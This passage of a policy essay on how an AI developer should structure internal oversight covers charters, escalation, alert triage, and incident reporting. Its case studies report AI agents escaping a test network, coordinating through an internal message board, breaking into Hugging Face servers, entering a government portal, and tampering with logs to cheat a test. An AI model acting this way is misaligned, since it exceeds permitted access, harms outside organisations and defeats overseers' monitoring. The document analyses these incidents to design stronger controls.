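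Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define independence, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real, and the European code shows that it can be filled. The code's definition of "independent external" excludes anyone with a financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

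The signatories answer this objection partly in the document, where they write that they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not any law requires them, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitment a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also thinks the Accord is in many ways a positive step, but that it leaves questions open. None of this resolves the objection, because a company can still withdraw if it changes its mind.

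California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that publicly claims to have the Accord's four layers but doesn't have them could therefore face a penalty under SB 53, even though the Accord itself carries no penalties. If a company copies the four layers into its frontier AI framework, it must comply with them.

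### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, before the Accord, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would require developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo audits twice a year by private organisations certified by a federal body. It would also bar states for three years from making laws on how companies build AI models.

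The sponsors later split the draft and put its safety rules, including outside verification, into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. According to Trahan's office, the plan would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a developer's state duties might change or end. OpenAI has endorsed the idea of mandatory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

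The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form the new majority's work on AI will take. One proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go beyond periodic audits by stationing independent examiners inside the companies, as federal supervisors already do at large banks. A developer can't plan around any particular bill, but nearly every version would give outsiders a right to test the developer's controls.

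### What directors owe under Delaware law

Anthropic, OpenAI and many other American companies are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe duties under that state's law. One is a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or set them up and then consciously failed to oversee them.

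This standard is very hard to meet. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The suit against its directors still failed because they had set up a reporting system, even though it hadn't worked. Carelessness alone doesn't make directors liable, and the judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest kind of claim to win in corporate law.

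Shareholder suits sometimes get past the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who ate contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report to it on food safety, even though safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. Managers had received warnings about contamination that never reached the directors. Similar reasoning could apply to a company that makes only AI models.

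Courts have been less willing to hold directors liable for misjudging business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's mortgage losses, reasoning that the oversight duty mainly concerns illegal conduct. SB 53 may narrow this gap for AI developers. In California, a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework is now a violation of law as well as poor risk management, and a Caremark system is supposed to detect violations of law.

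In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, as well as directors, owe the duty of oversight, usually within their own areas. If the head of the oversight body is an officer, she owes the company a duty to pass serious warnings upward.

Even so, the Caremark duty gives directors a strong reason to have a reporting system but only a weak reason to make it a good one. Even a mediocre quarterly report would probably protect them if it covered all six teams. Their legal risk rises if the report contains a clear warning, such as a finding that the coding agents' monitor misses five out of six cases of misuse, because a board that reads the warning and does nothing appears to have consciously ignored it. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages normally go to the company. People harmed by the model would have to seek compensation under some other law.

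### Choices left to the developer

Commitment 8, SB 53 and the Accord all let the developer decide whether its internal oversight should be one body. The Accord mentions "an internal team", but its wording is so loose that a company with several teams could hardly be in breach. Commitment 8 does prevent a single department from owning the risks, monitoring them and giving assurance about them, at least in a company that relies on the presumption. The executives who run research and products must own the risks, and someone else must do the monitoring.

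The laws and pledges are less clear on whether the body may also run the controls. SB 53 contains no rule on this. Commitment 8 treats managing the safeguards as part of ownership, which fits poorly with a central risk team that operates the misuse filters for all six teams. The developer could answer that the team only supports the product executives, who remain responsible. The Accord's wording suggests that oversight and operation should be separate, but does not require it.

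The texts create points at which someone must decide whether to release a model, but they do not give that decision to the oversight body. Under the European code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to require an updated risk report must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its assessments before deployment. Neither Commitment 8 nor SB 53 gives the people who monitor risk a veto, and the Accord does not mention release decisions, so a developer could comply with all three while overruling its oversight body's objections to every launch.

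## Setting the body's powers and reporting lines

The oversight body's charter mostly determines whether anyone has to take its objections seriously. In the charter, the board of directors sets the body's remit, access, powers and reporting lines. Other industries have model clauses for such a charter. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) cover internal audit in any kind of organisation. The Basel Committee (2012), an international group of bank supervisors, revised its guidance on internal audit in banks after the financial crisis, and its current text is *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026).

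Neither text binds an AI developer, and both cover only internal audit. For a second-line body, such as the example developer's central risk team, the closest model is the committee's corporate governance chapter, which describes the post of chief risk officer. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, publishes the chapter.

### Remit and access

The Basel Committee wants every activity and entity of a bank to fall within internal audit's scope, including outsourced work. The Institute of Internal Auditors lets an organisation restrict the scope to certain regions or divisions. A developer with that freedom might leave out its researchers and testers. That would be a mistake, because the internal body may be the only one to cover the use of models inside the company before release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez,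 Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that outside assurance rarely covers this use.

The remit clause should cover any use of any version of the model, without naming the six teams. If it named them, a seventh team would be outside the remit until somebody amended the charter.

The Basel Committee says the charter should let auditors talk to any staff member and give them "full and unconditional access to any records, files, data and physical properties". That includes committee minutes, which can show who raised a concern and what happened to it. Drafts can show this too, as with the figure deleted from Wells Fargo's board presentation.

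Unconditional access is harder to defend at an AI developer than at a bank because the developer's records include the model itself, and every extra person who can copy the weights gives a thief another way in. Gomez and colleagues accept that technical access improves an audit but also increases the security risk. Their options for managing that risk include tiers of access, clean rooms for handling sensitive material, and access that expires. The charter can let the security team decide how an auditor reads sensitive material without letting it refuse access. It should also set a deadline for answering requests, perhaps two working days, because the Institute of Internal Auditors counts late answers, like refusals, as interference.

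### Reporting to the board without edits

A chief audit executive usually has two reporting lines. The functional line, for the substance of the work, runs to the board, which approves the charter, audit plan and budget and receives the results. The administrative line, for everyday matters such as expenses and personnel paperwork, often runs to a member of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors recommends that this person be the chief executive, since the auditor needs enough standing to argue with other executives.

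An administrative line to anyone lower can create a conflict of interest. The standards give the example of an auditor who has to audit the treasury while reporting to the chief financial officer, who runs it. At the example developer, a similar conflict would arise if the body's head reported to the head of research and had to examine how researchers use unreleased models.

The charter should also let the body report to the board without management's edits. Product executives and lawyers concerned about the directors' legal risk may want softer wording. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats pressure to suppress or change findings as a threat to independence. It also expects auditors to discuss disagreements with senior managers first, so that the board gets an accurate account that includes management's view. A charter can meet both demands by giving management, say, five working days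 to point out errors and attach a reply, while the body keeps control of the text.

Some concerns are easier to raise with the board when management is not in the room. The standards call for the board to meet the chief audit executive alone at least once a year, and they describe quarterly meetings as leading practice. The BIS chapter provides for chief risk officers to have a similar opportunity. The Basel Committee adds that the head of internal audit should inform the board if the risk function and senior management disagree significantly about how much risk the bank faces and the risk function has not already done so.

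### Budget, appointment and pay

An oversight body may have all the formal rights it needs but too few people to use them. Under both sets of rules, the board or its audit committee approves internal audit's budget, and the Basel Committee wants that budget to be flexible enough to respond when risks change. An AI developer's oversight body also needs a guaranteed share of computing power, because an auditor who wants to rerun a safety test would otherwise compete for chips with the teams she is checking.

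The rules for chief risk officers protect the postholder more than the rules for chief auditors do. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' rules, the board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal but has only a say in the executive's pay and performance review. In the BIS chapter, the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and the bank publicly discloses a removal. According to caalley, a website for Indian accountants, rules from India's central bank will also set a term of office from 1 January 2027. Banks' heads of risk, compliance and internal audit will ordinarily get at least three years in the job, and removing one early will require the board's approval.

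An AI developer could adopt all of these protections. Public disclosure may be the most useful of them, because it still has some effect when the board sides with the chief executive.

The head's pay can bias her judgment even if the board sets it. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against linking an auditor's pay to the revenue growth of the activity she reviews. It also warns against paying by the number of findings, which would reward trivial complaints. Company shares can also create a conflict of interest, because a successful launch may raise their value. A higher salary in place of shares would remove that conflict, but might put off some good candidates.

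### Auditing one's former work

The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors are not objective about activities they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The Basel Committee requires a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period but does not specify how long. The BIS chapter says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run, and sets no time after which they may.

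Suppose the engineer who wrote the coding agents' permission rule joins internal audit in January. She can audit the consumer app immediately, but can't audit the coding agents until the following January. By then the team may have replaced her rule twice, so a one-year wait does more to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work at an AI developer than at a bank. But she may still share the team's idea of what counts as a dangerous command, and the standards allow a longer wait if a year is not enough.

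The rule against auditing one's own work is hardest to follow where experts are scarce. If only three people at the company understand the tests for biological weapons risk, and all three helped write them, the company will have to hire someone from outside to audit the tests.

A similar rule applies to the chief audit executive. If she runs the misuse monitors for six months while the company looks for a permanent manager, an independent third party has to provide assurance on them for those six months and the following 12.

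### Three places to put the body

The choice of reporting line largely determines which job the body can do well.

| Placement | Who can remove the head | Strength | Weakness | Job it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety head under the chief executive | The chief executive | Close to the engineers; can get faults fixed quickly | The board may hear only what the chief executive passes on | Running the monitors and repairing them |
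| Chief risk officer with direct access to the board | The board or its risk committee | Can challenge a launch in advance and tell the board if overruled | Takes part in decisions, so cannot vouch for them independently | Writing standards and challenging releases |
| Internal audit under a board committee | The board, through its committee | Can report on everyone, including the other two | Works periodically and from samples | Testing whether the monitoring and the challenge work |

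The example developer's central risk team belongs in the second row. A small company may be unable to afford three separate functions and want to give two of the jobs to one person. The BIS chapter generally opposes this, and says that a chief operating officer or chief auditor should not also be the chief risk officer. It makes an exception for small banks if the two roles are compatible. A developer that has to merge two rows should merge the first two, since both are management jobs, and hire an outside firm for internal audit if necessary.

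### From seeing to vetoing

The body's powers can be ranked by how much control they take away from the deployment team. Suppose the coding agents team wants to remove the permission prompt that appears before the agent deletes files.

| Power | What the body may do | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| See | Read the test results and logs | All three functions |
| Question | Demand a written answer by a set date | All three functions |
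| Escalate | Take a poor answer to the chief executive or the board committee | All three functions |
| Hold | Stop the change for a fixed period | The safety head and the chief risk officer |
| Veto | Stop the change until the body agrees or the board overrules it | The chief risk officer, for a few kinds of decision |

A hold ends by itself, so the body can use one on a suspicion it hasn't yet checked. It needs to be more certain before it issues a veto, because the team may have no other way forward.

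At a release gate, the body may have the power to withhold consent or only to object. If its consent is required, nothing launches until it agrees. If it can only object, a launch can go ahead when it says nothing, or over its objection if the executive in charge accepts the risk.

The choice between requiring the body's consent and letting it only object matters most when the body has no time to review a launch. The overloaded body in the earlier example can study only one launch in ten. If the other nine need its consent, they will either wait or, more likely, get an approval that means little. If the body may only object, the nine will launch unreviewed, but at least nobody will assume the body checked them.

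Requiring the body's consent also puts the burden of proof on the team, which has to show that its product is safe enough. If the body may only object, it has to show that the product is too dangerous, usually with less information than the team has.

A chief risk officer may sit on the committee that approves large loans, but the BIS chapter notes that this puts him in a difficult position if he later has to criticise a loan he approved. Some banks therefore let him block loans but not approve them. The distinction is fairly thin, because he may still feel a need to defend a loan he could have blocked, though he won't have approved it himself.

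The example developer should need the body's consent to launch a new model or weaken a safeguard, because a mistake could do severe harm. For most other launches, the right to object is enough if the executive who overrides an objection signs a written statement of the reasons and the board committee sees it within a day or two.

The board can also set rules that block some launches automatically. According to the BIS chapter, a bank should delay a new product until it has adequate processes for managing the risks. A developer could similarly rule that no model is released until its safety tests are complete. A missing test would then block the launch without anyone needing the courage to veto it.

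### Why the auditor should not have a veto

Internal audit should have no power beyond escalation. Suppose it had a veto, and in March it blocks a launch by the coding agents team because of a weak filter. The team asks what would be good enough, the auditor describes a stronger filter, the team builds it, and in April the auditor lifts the veto. In September the filter fails, and the board asks whether the April decision was sound. The auditor can't give an independent answer, because she made that decision and more or less specified the filter.

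The Basel Committee says that auditors should not design or select controls or interfere in business decisions, though they may influence those decisions by challenging management. Even an unused veto over launches would be a problem, because the auditor would have implicitly approved every launch that went ahead.

If the central risk team has the veto instead, it makes the decisions in March and April, and the auditor can examine them without having taken part. She might find that the risk team gave way too early, or that it never tested the stronger filter properly. Gomez and colleagues include release gates, escalation and override controls among the things internal audit could review. They rate audits of such governance arrangements as cheaper than audits of the models themselves and slower to go out of date.

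Because of this separation, an auditor who discovers on a Friday night that an agent is attacking other companies' servers cannot stop it herself. The charter should therefore name someone who can, such as the chief risk officer, and require that person to respond within hours. For less urgent problems, the Basel Committee calls for the head of internal audit to tell the board which findings management has not fixed.

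### What a hold is worth

Suppose a two-week hold would cost the developer $40 million in lost revenue and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. The expected saving is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is $10 million more than the hold would cost, so the hold is worthwhile.

Now suppose the deployment team would lose all of the revenue if it waited but bear only a tenth of the harm if it launched, with the rest falling on other teams and the public. Waiting would save the team $5 million and cost it $40 million, so it launches. Waiting would be in the team's own interest only if it bore at least 80% of the harm.

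An overseer can have the opposite bias. If the body would be blamed for an accident but loses nothing from a delay, it has a reason to hold the launch even when the chance of an accident is one in 100,000. At those odds, the expected saving from a hold is only $50,000. Someone who answers for both the revenue and the harm should therefore decide on long holds.

Short holds cost much less. At the same daily rate, a three-day hold costs about $8.6 million, which is worth paying if three days are enough to remove a risk of 0.17% or more. The body could reasonably order a three-day hold on its own authority and leave longer holds to the chief executive or the board committee.

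The example assumes that the hold removes the risk completely. If two weeks of testing would find the fault only half the time, the saving falls to $25 million and the hold is no longer worth its cost. The example also treats the 1% as known, although nobody can measure the chance of a rare accident so precisely. The hold is worth its cost only if that chance is above 0.8%, and in a real dispute the team and the body would probably give estimates on either side of that figure.

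The $5 billion may include deaths, which many people would refuse to weigh against revenue. The calculation also leaves out what users gain from having the product two weeks earlier, and whether a competitor might launch something more dangerous in the meantime.

### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its 2003 report that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

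NASA was under pressure to keep to a schedule because it had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. When a shuttle lost a similar piece of foam in October 2002, managers let flights continue before resolving the problem. The chair of Columbia's mission management team was also due to help manage the launch of a later flight, which NASA would have had to delay if it had judged the foam strike dangerous.

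NASA normally required engineers to show that a shuttle was safe, but during Columbia's flight, the worried engineers found that they had to prove it was unsafe. In practice, they could object but had no other power.

Safety staff attended the mission's meetings, but the investigators found them passive. The staff also got most of their funding from the shuttle programme, which the investigators thought made it harder for them to give independent advice. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission had already recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created an office at its headquarters but did not give it that authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended on the programmes and NASA's regional centres for money.

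The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, alone grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Under the Three Lines Model, this is a second-line body with a strong veto, so someone else would have to audit it.

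NASA at first followed the recommendation fairly closely. Its chief engineer became the technical authority and appointed specialists with power over standards and exceptions to them. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved much of this authority to engineers and safety staff at its centres. It kept their funding separate from the programmes and let them take a disagreement up level by level to the administrator. The role survived, but more as part of the centres' ordinary management than as the separate organisation the investigators had wanted.

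The administrator, Michael Griffin, could still overrule it. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. Griffin decided to launch, partly because the crew could take shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials had objected openly, and Griffin was accountable for the result.

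The shuttle landed safely, but one safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right. The later record also cannot show that the new arrangement reduced the risk. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three.

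## Getting information from the teams to the body and the board

Griffin could overrule his two officials because their objections had reached him. An oversight body can likewise hold or veto a launch only if it hears that something is wrong, and the first person to notice usually works several levels below anyone with that power. At the example developer, the central risk team receives these warnings. Internal audit has no role in the reporting chain so that it can later check how well the chain worked.

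### The path of a warning

Suppose one of the developer's coding agents starts opening files on a computer it has no permission to use. The table shows how the warning would pass from the team to the oversight body and then the board, with time limits that a charter might set for a serious case.

| Step | What goes forward | Who sends it | Time limit | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From log to alert | The record of the run, with a flag | Monitoring software | Minutes | No monitor covers that environment, or nobody kept the log |
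| From alert to incident | A short entry in the incident register | The deployment team's reviewer on duty | 30 minutes | The reviewer has closed a hundred false alarms and closes this one too |
| From the team to the oversight body | The entry, with a link to the log | The team's incident lead | 4 hours | The team rates the incident as minor or treats it as a technical fault |
| From the body to executives and the other five teams | A warning and a recommended action | The central risk team's duty officer | 24 hours | It reaches people who cannot act on it |
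| From the body to the board committee | A one-page notice | The chief risk officer | 7 days | It waits for the quarterly report, where an average hides it |

Some warnings are lost at every handover. If 90% of serious warnings get through each of the three handovers between the log and the oversight body, only 73% arrive. Making one handover perfect would raise that to 81%. Adding a separate route that catches half of all serious warnings, such as a confidential channel for staff, would instead raise it from 73% to 86%, provided the new route doesn't fail for the same reasons as the main one.

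### Two thousand alerts a day

Reviewers have a hard job because harmful runs are so rare that even a seemingly accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose the six teams' agents complete 2 million runs a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 18 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 112 is real.

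If an alert takes ten minutes to review and a reviewer can do six hours of this work a day, the developer needs 56 reviewers on duty every day, which means nearly 80 on the payroll to cover weekends. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every three days. Reviewers will probably start closing alerts without much thought, because doing so would be right 99% of the time.

The developer could make the detector stricter, so that it flags only a tenth as many harmless runs but catches 70% of the harmful ones. It could also have the deployment teams sort the alerts first. The table assumes that sorting takes two minutes per alert, removes 95% of the false alerts and discards one true alert a day. The central risk team then spends half an hour on each remaining alert.

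| Arrangement | Alerts reaching the centre each day | Harmful runs found | Harmful runs missed | Reviewers on duty, local and central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre reviews everything | 2,018 | 18 | 2 | 56 |
| Stricter detector, the centre reviews everything | 214 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Teams sort first, the centre reviews the rest | 117 | 17 | 3 | 21 |

The stricter detector needs the fewest people but misses three times as many harmful runs as the original. Local sorting keeps most of the benefit of the sensitive detector with well under half the staff, because people who know a product can quickly dismiss its usual false alarms. The coding agents team, for example, will recognise a routine clean-up script that looks like sabotage to an outsider.

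A team may close alerts it should have passed on. To check for this, the central risk team can reread a random 2% of the closed alerts, about 38 a day. If the teams wrongly close one real alert a day, the central team will find about one every seven weeks. If they wrongly close nine a day, it will find five or six a month. Sampling will catch few of the individual mistakes, but it will show when a team is careless.

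Some alerts need a stronger check. If an agent reaches a system outside the company or alters the records of its own conduct, an alert should go directly to the central body, whatever the team thinks of the incident. What the team knows can make it too ready to accept an innocent explanation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their sealed-off network and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Staff had been seeing signs of trouble since May. OpenAI sets out the sequence of events in its technical report.

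| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | One internal team | Nobody grasped its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | On-call responders | Traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A crashed internal service, with signs that somebody had taken control of it | Incident responders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
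| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence of a link to the attack on Hugging Face | Incident responders | Told Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 27 June, the monitoring software raised an alarm and the responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but the decision that followed was a mistake. This was harder to recognise at the time, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to look like an attack.

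The responders' knowledge also failed to spread. On 27 June they worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board. When the service crashed a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company treated the crash as a security flaw, fixed it and told the service's maker. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

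OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. The company has monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it has admitted that they did not run on these tests, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's oversight since its restructuring. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July.

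OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for. And a page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test, which the responders on 27 June did not do.

Outsiders have checked part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises for METR and another research group, Redwood Research. They mainly studied how the agents behaved, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the period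 as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes May, so OpenAI is the only source for what staff noticed that month.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier runs and found more cases. In one, on 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicine had gained access to non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister released to parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the case internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

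Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between an OpenAI agent's access and the company's notice to the agency. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the agency. Faster escalation could have shortened only this second period, and shortening the first would have required better monitoring.

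The retrospective search was partly successful but expensive. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have stayed undiscovered if the company had not sent the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the size of the review at around 50 petabytes of data and its cost at more than $500,000 a day.

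Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. This reason has some merit, since OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents, and a mistaken notice wastes the time of a security team that may have real intruders to deal with. But a short notice can avoid most of this problem by stating what the sender doesn't yet know. Kwon himself told the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

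Sending a notice does not guarantee that anyone reads it. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff began to deal with it almost 36 hours later. They took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw, and rated its impact as "low". The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The prime minister later said that the delay in informing the government, and the way OpenAI had done it, were unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

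A developer should count a serious notice as delivered only when a named person at the receiving end has confirmed it, and should telephone if nobody does. The same rule is useful inside the company. If the duty officer doesn't acknowledge a page within five minutes, the page should go to her deputy.

### One record for each incident

Both cases would have been easier to handle with a good common record. The example developer's register should have a single form for all six teams, short enough to fill in during an emergency:

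- when the event happened, when somebody first noticed it, and when the oversight body heard;
- the model version, the deployment team and any shared service involved;
- what happened and what nobody yet knows;
- whether it affected anyone outside the company;
- the severity level, and who chose it;
- each decision, including a decision to do nothing, with a name and a reason;
- the next deadline and the person who has to meet it.

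The three times in the first line let readers tell slow detection from slow escalation, as with Medicare's 55 and 29 days. The field for shared services would help staff connect incidents. An engineer recording the July crash at OpenAI in such a register would have seen the June alert under the same service, and perhaps the May observation too.

Including a field for what is still unknown on the report form makes it acceptable for teams to file early. Under a framework OpenAI published in September, its investigators consider a similar question and whether the case affected anyone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

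A register only helps if someone enforces its deadlines. Services Australia had trouble with its own reporting long before OpenAI's email. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to Australia's privacy regulator over seven years. The agency sent 71% of the reports 50 or more days after learning of the breach. In 2023 its internal auditors found that it was missing a 30-day legal limit for assessing breaches, and recommended a central register. The agency marked the recommendation as closed a month later, but the federal auditor has not verified that the agency carried it out.

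### Severity levels and time limits

An incident's severity level determines how quickly the body and the board hear about it, so a team that wants to avoid attention has a reason to choose a low level. These levels would suit the example developer.

| Level | What it covers | The oversight body hears within | The board committee hears within | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent reaches a system outside the company without permission, or alters records of its own conduct | 30 minutes | 24 hours | The run stops |
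| Serious | An agent crosses a boundary inside the company, or one fault weakens several products | 4 hours | 7 days | The activity pauses after 24 hours |
| Moderate | A safeguard fails on one product, with no known harm | 2 working days | The next quarterly report | The level rises to serious after 10 working days |
| Minor | A fault that the team can fix alone | The monthly count | A total in the quarterly report | The team sets its own deadline |

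The levels depend mainly on which safeguard failed, and secondarily on how much harm followed. Services Australia's "low" rating was partly reasonable as a measure of lost data, since there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but it understated the danger of an AI agent forcing its way into a government system without anyone asking it to. Rating every incident by the worst thing that might have happened would be the opposite mistake, because nearly all of them would then be critical. Anyone should be able to raise an incident's level, but only the central risk team should be able to lower it.

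The last column matters most because it means nobody has to be brave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its most severe alerts. It aims to have its monitoring system notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. Finding the source of the alert would not have been enough, because the alert was not false.

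The rule works only if a small share of alerts trigger it. If all 2,018 alerts in the earlier example set off a page, staff would get 84 an hour. If 1% did, they would get about 20 a day, nearly all of them false, which a rota of a few people can manage. Pausing a test 20 times a day wastes some computing time, but pausing a customer's agent halfway through a task can do damage, so on commercial products the automatic stop should apply only to the run that triggered the alert.

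Deadlines for telling outsiders need to be considered separately. OpenAI's framework aims to publish cases of misalignment, or unintended behaviour, within six business days if they are simple and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, so the most serious incidents have no fixed deadline.

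This is reasonable for publication, since a public account might help others exploit a flaw before its owner has fixed it, but that risk is no reason to delay telling the owner. The example developer could require a first notice to any affected organisation within 24 hours of a credible finding, and an update every three days until the case is closed. That would leave several days to prepare the report that the European code requires for a serious cybersecurity breach.

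### Reading the logs directly

With direct access to the logs, the central risk team can look for things a deployment team did not notice and compare the six teams' logs. It still needs the teams' reports, because a log seldom shows why an agent had certain permissions or what a customer was trying to do.

Logs can also be wrong. In a summary of the METR and Redwood investigation, Greenblatt (2026) mentions that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to cheat on the test. The central risk team should therefore keep its copy where neither the agents nor the team that runs them can change it.

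The developer has to keep logs long enough for somebody to read them. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which routine deletion destroyed key records before an investigation began, and suggest keeping flagged sessions for, say, 90 days. OpenAI took 55 days to discover the Medicare breach, which it found in a review of old runs. A 90-day rule would have covered that session only if somebody had flagged it at the time. For agents that can reach the internet, the developer should therefore keep at least the list of actions from every run, even if it deletes the conversations sooner.

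### Tiers, clean rooms and access that expires

The oversight body can have direct access without every member being able to read everything. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors need into four types by sensitivity. Organisation charts and policies are the least sensitive. Procedures and system documents come next, since they may show an attacker how a safeguard works. Interviews and incident records, the third type, reveal where people bypass the rules. Technical material, such as the model's weights and detailed logs, is the most dangerous if leaked.

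An auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a safeguard is well designed, but not whether it works. Gomez and colleagues describe three arrangements for limiting the risk of giving auditors more access, and a developer can combine them.

Tiered access gives each person only what their job requires. General auditors can use the company's ordinary systems to read, but not change, policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records. Technical evaluators may also examine model weights, dangerous-capability tests and evidence from security incidents.

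They do this in a clean room, a computing environment with no outside network connection and no way to export data. The clipboard, external drives and screen capture are disabled, and the system records what evaluators do. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that protect the weights, evaluators have to come to a secure room at the company's headquarters.

The company can also set access to expire and cap how much a person may request. OpenAI used both limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the hidden reasoning of two models during tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals.

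Gomez and colleagues wrote with audits in mind, and expiring access suits a six-week audit. But the central risk team has to respond to alerts every day, so it needs permanent access to alerts and the actions around them. It could request temporary access to the full conversation when it opens an incident.

A daily cap on sessions hardly hinders the body's work, since a reviewer who handles 36 alerts a day will rarely reach a limit of 100 sessions. Someone who stole her password would need about 55 years under that limit to copy a single day's 2 million runs. In an emergency, the duty officer could lift the cap for a few hours, and internal audit would later see that she had done so.

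### The cost of pooling sensitive data

The oversight body's records would be a valuable target because they would contain private conversations, customers' code and a list of the safeguards that have failed, with examples. Whether pooling these records raises the risk depends on what happens to the teams' originals.

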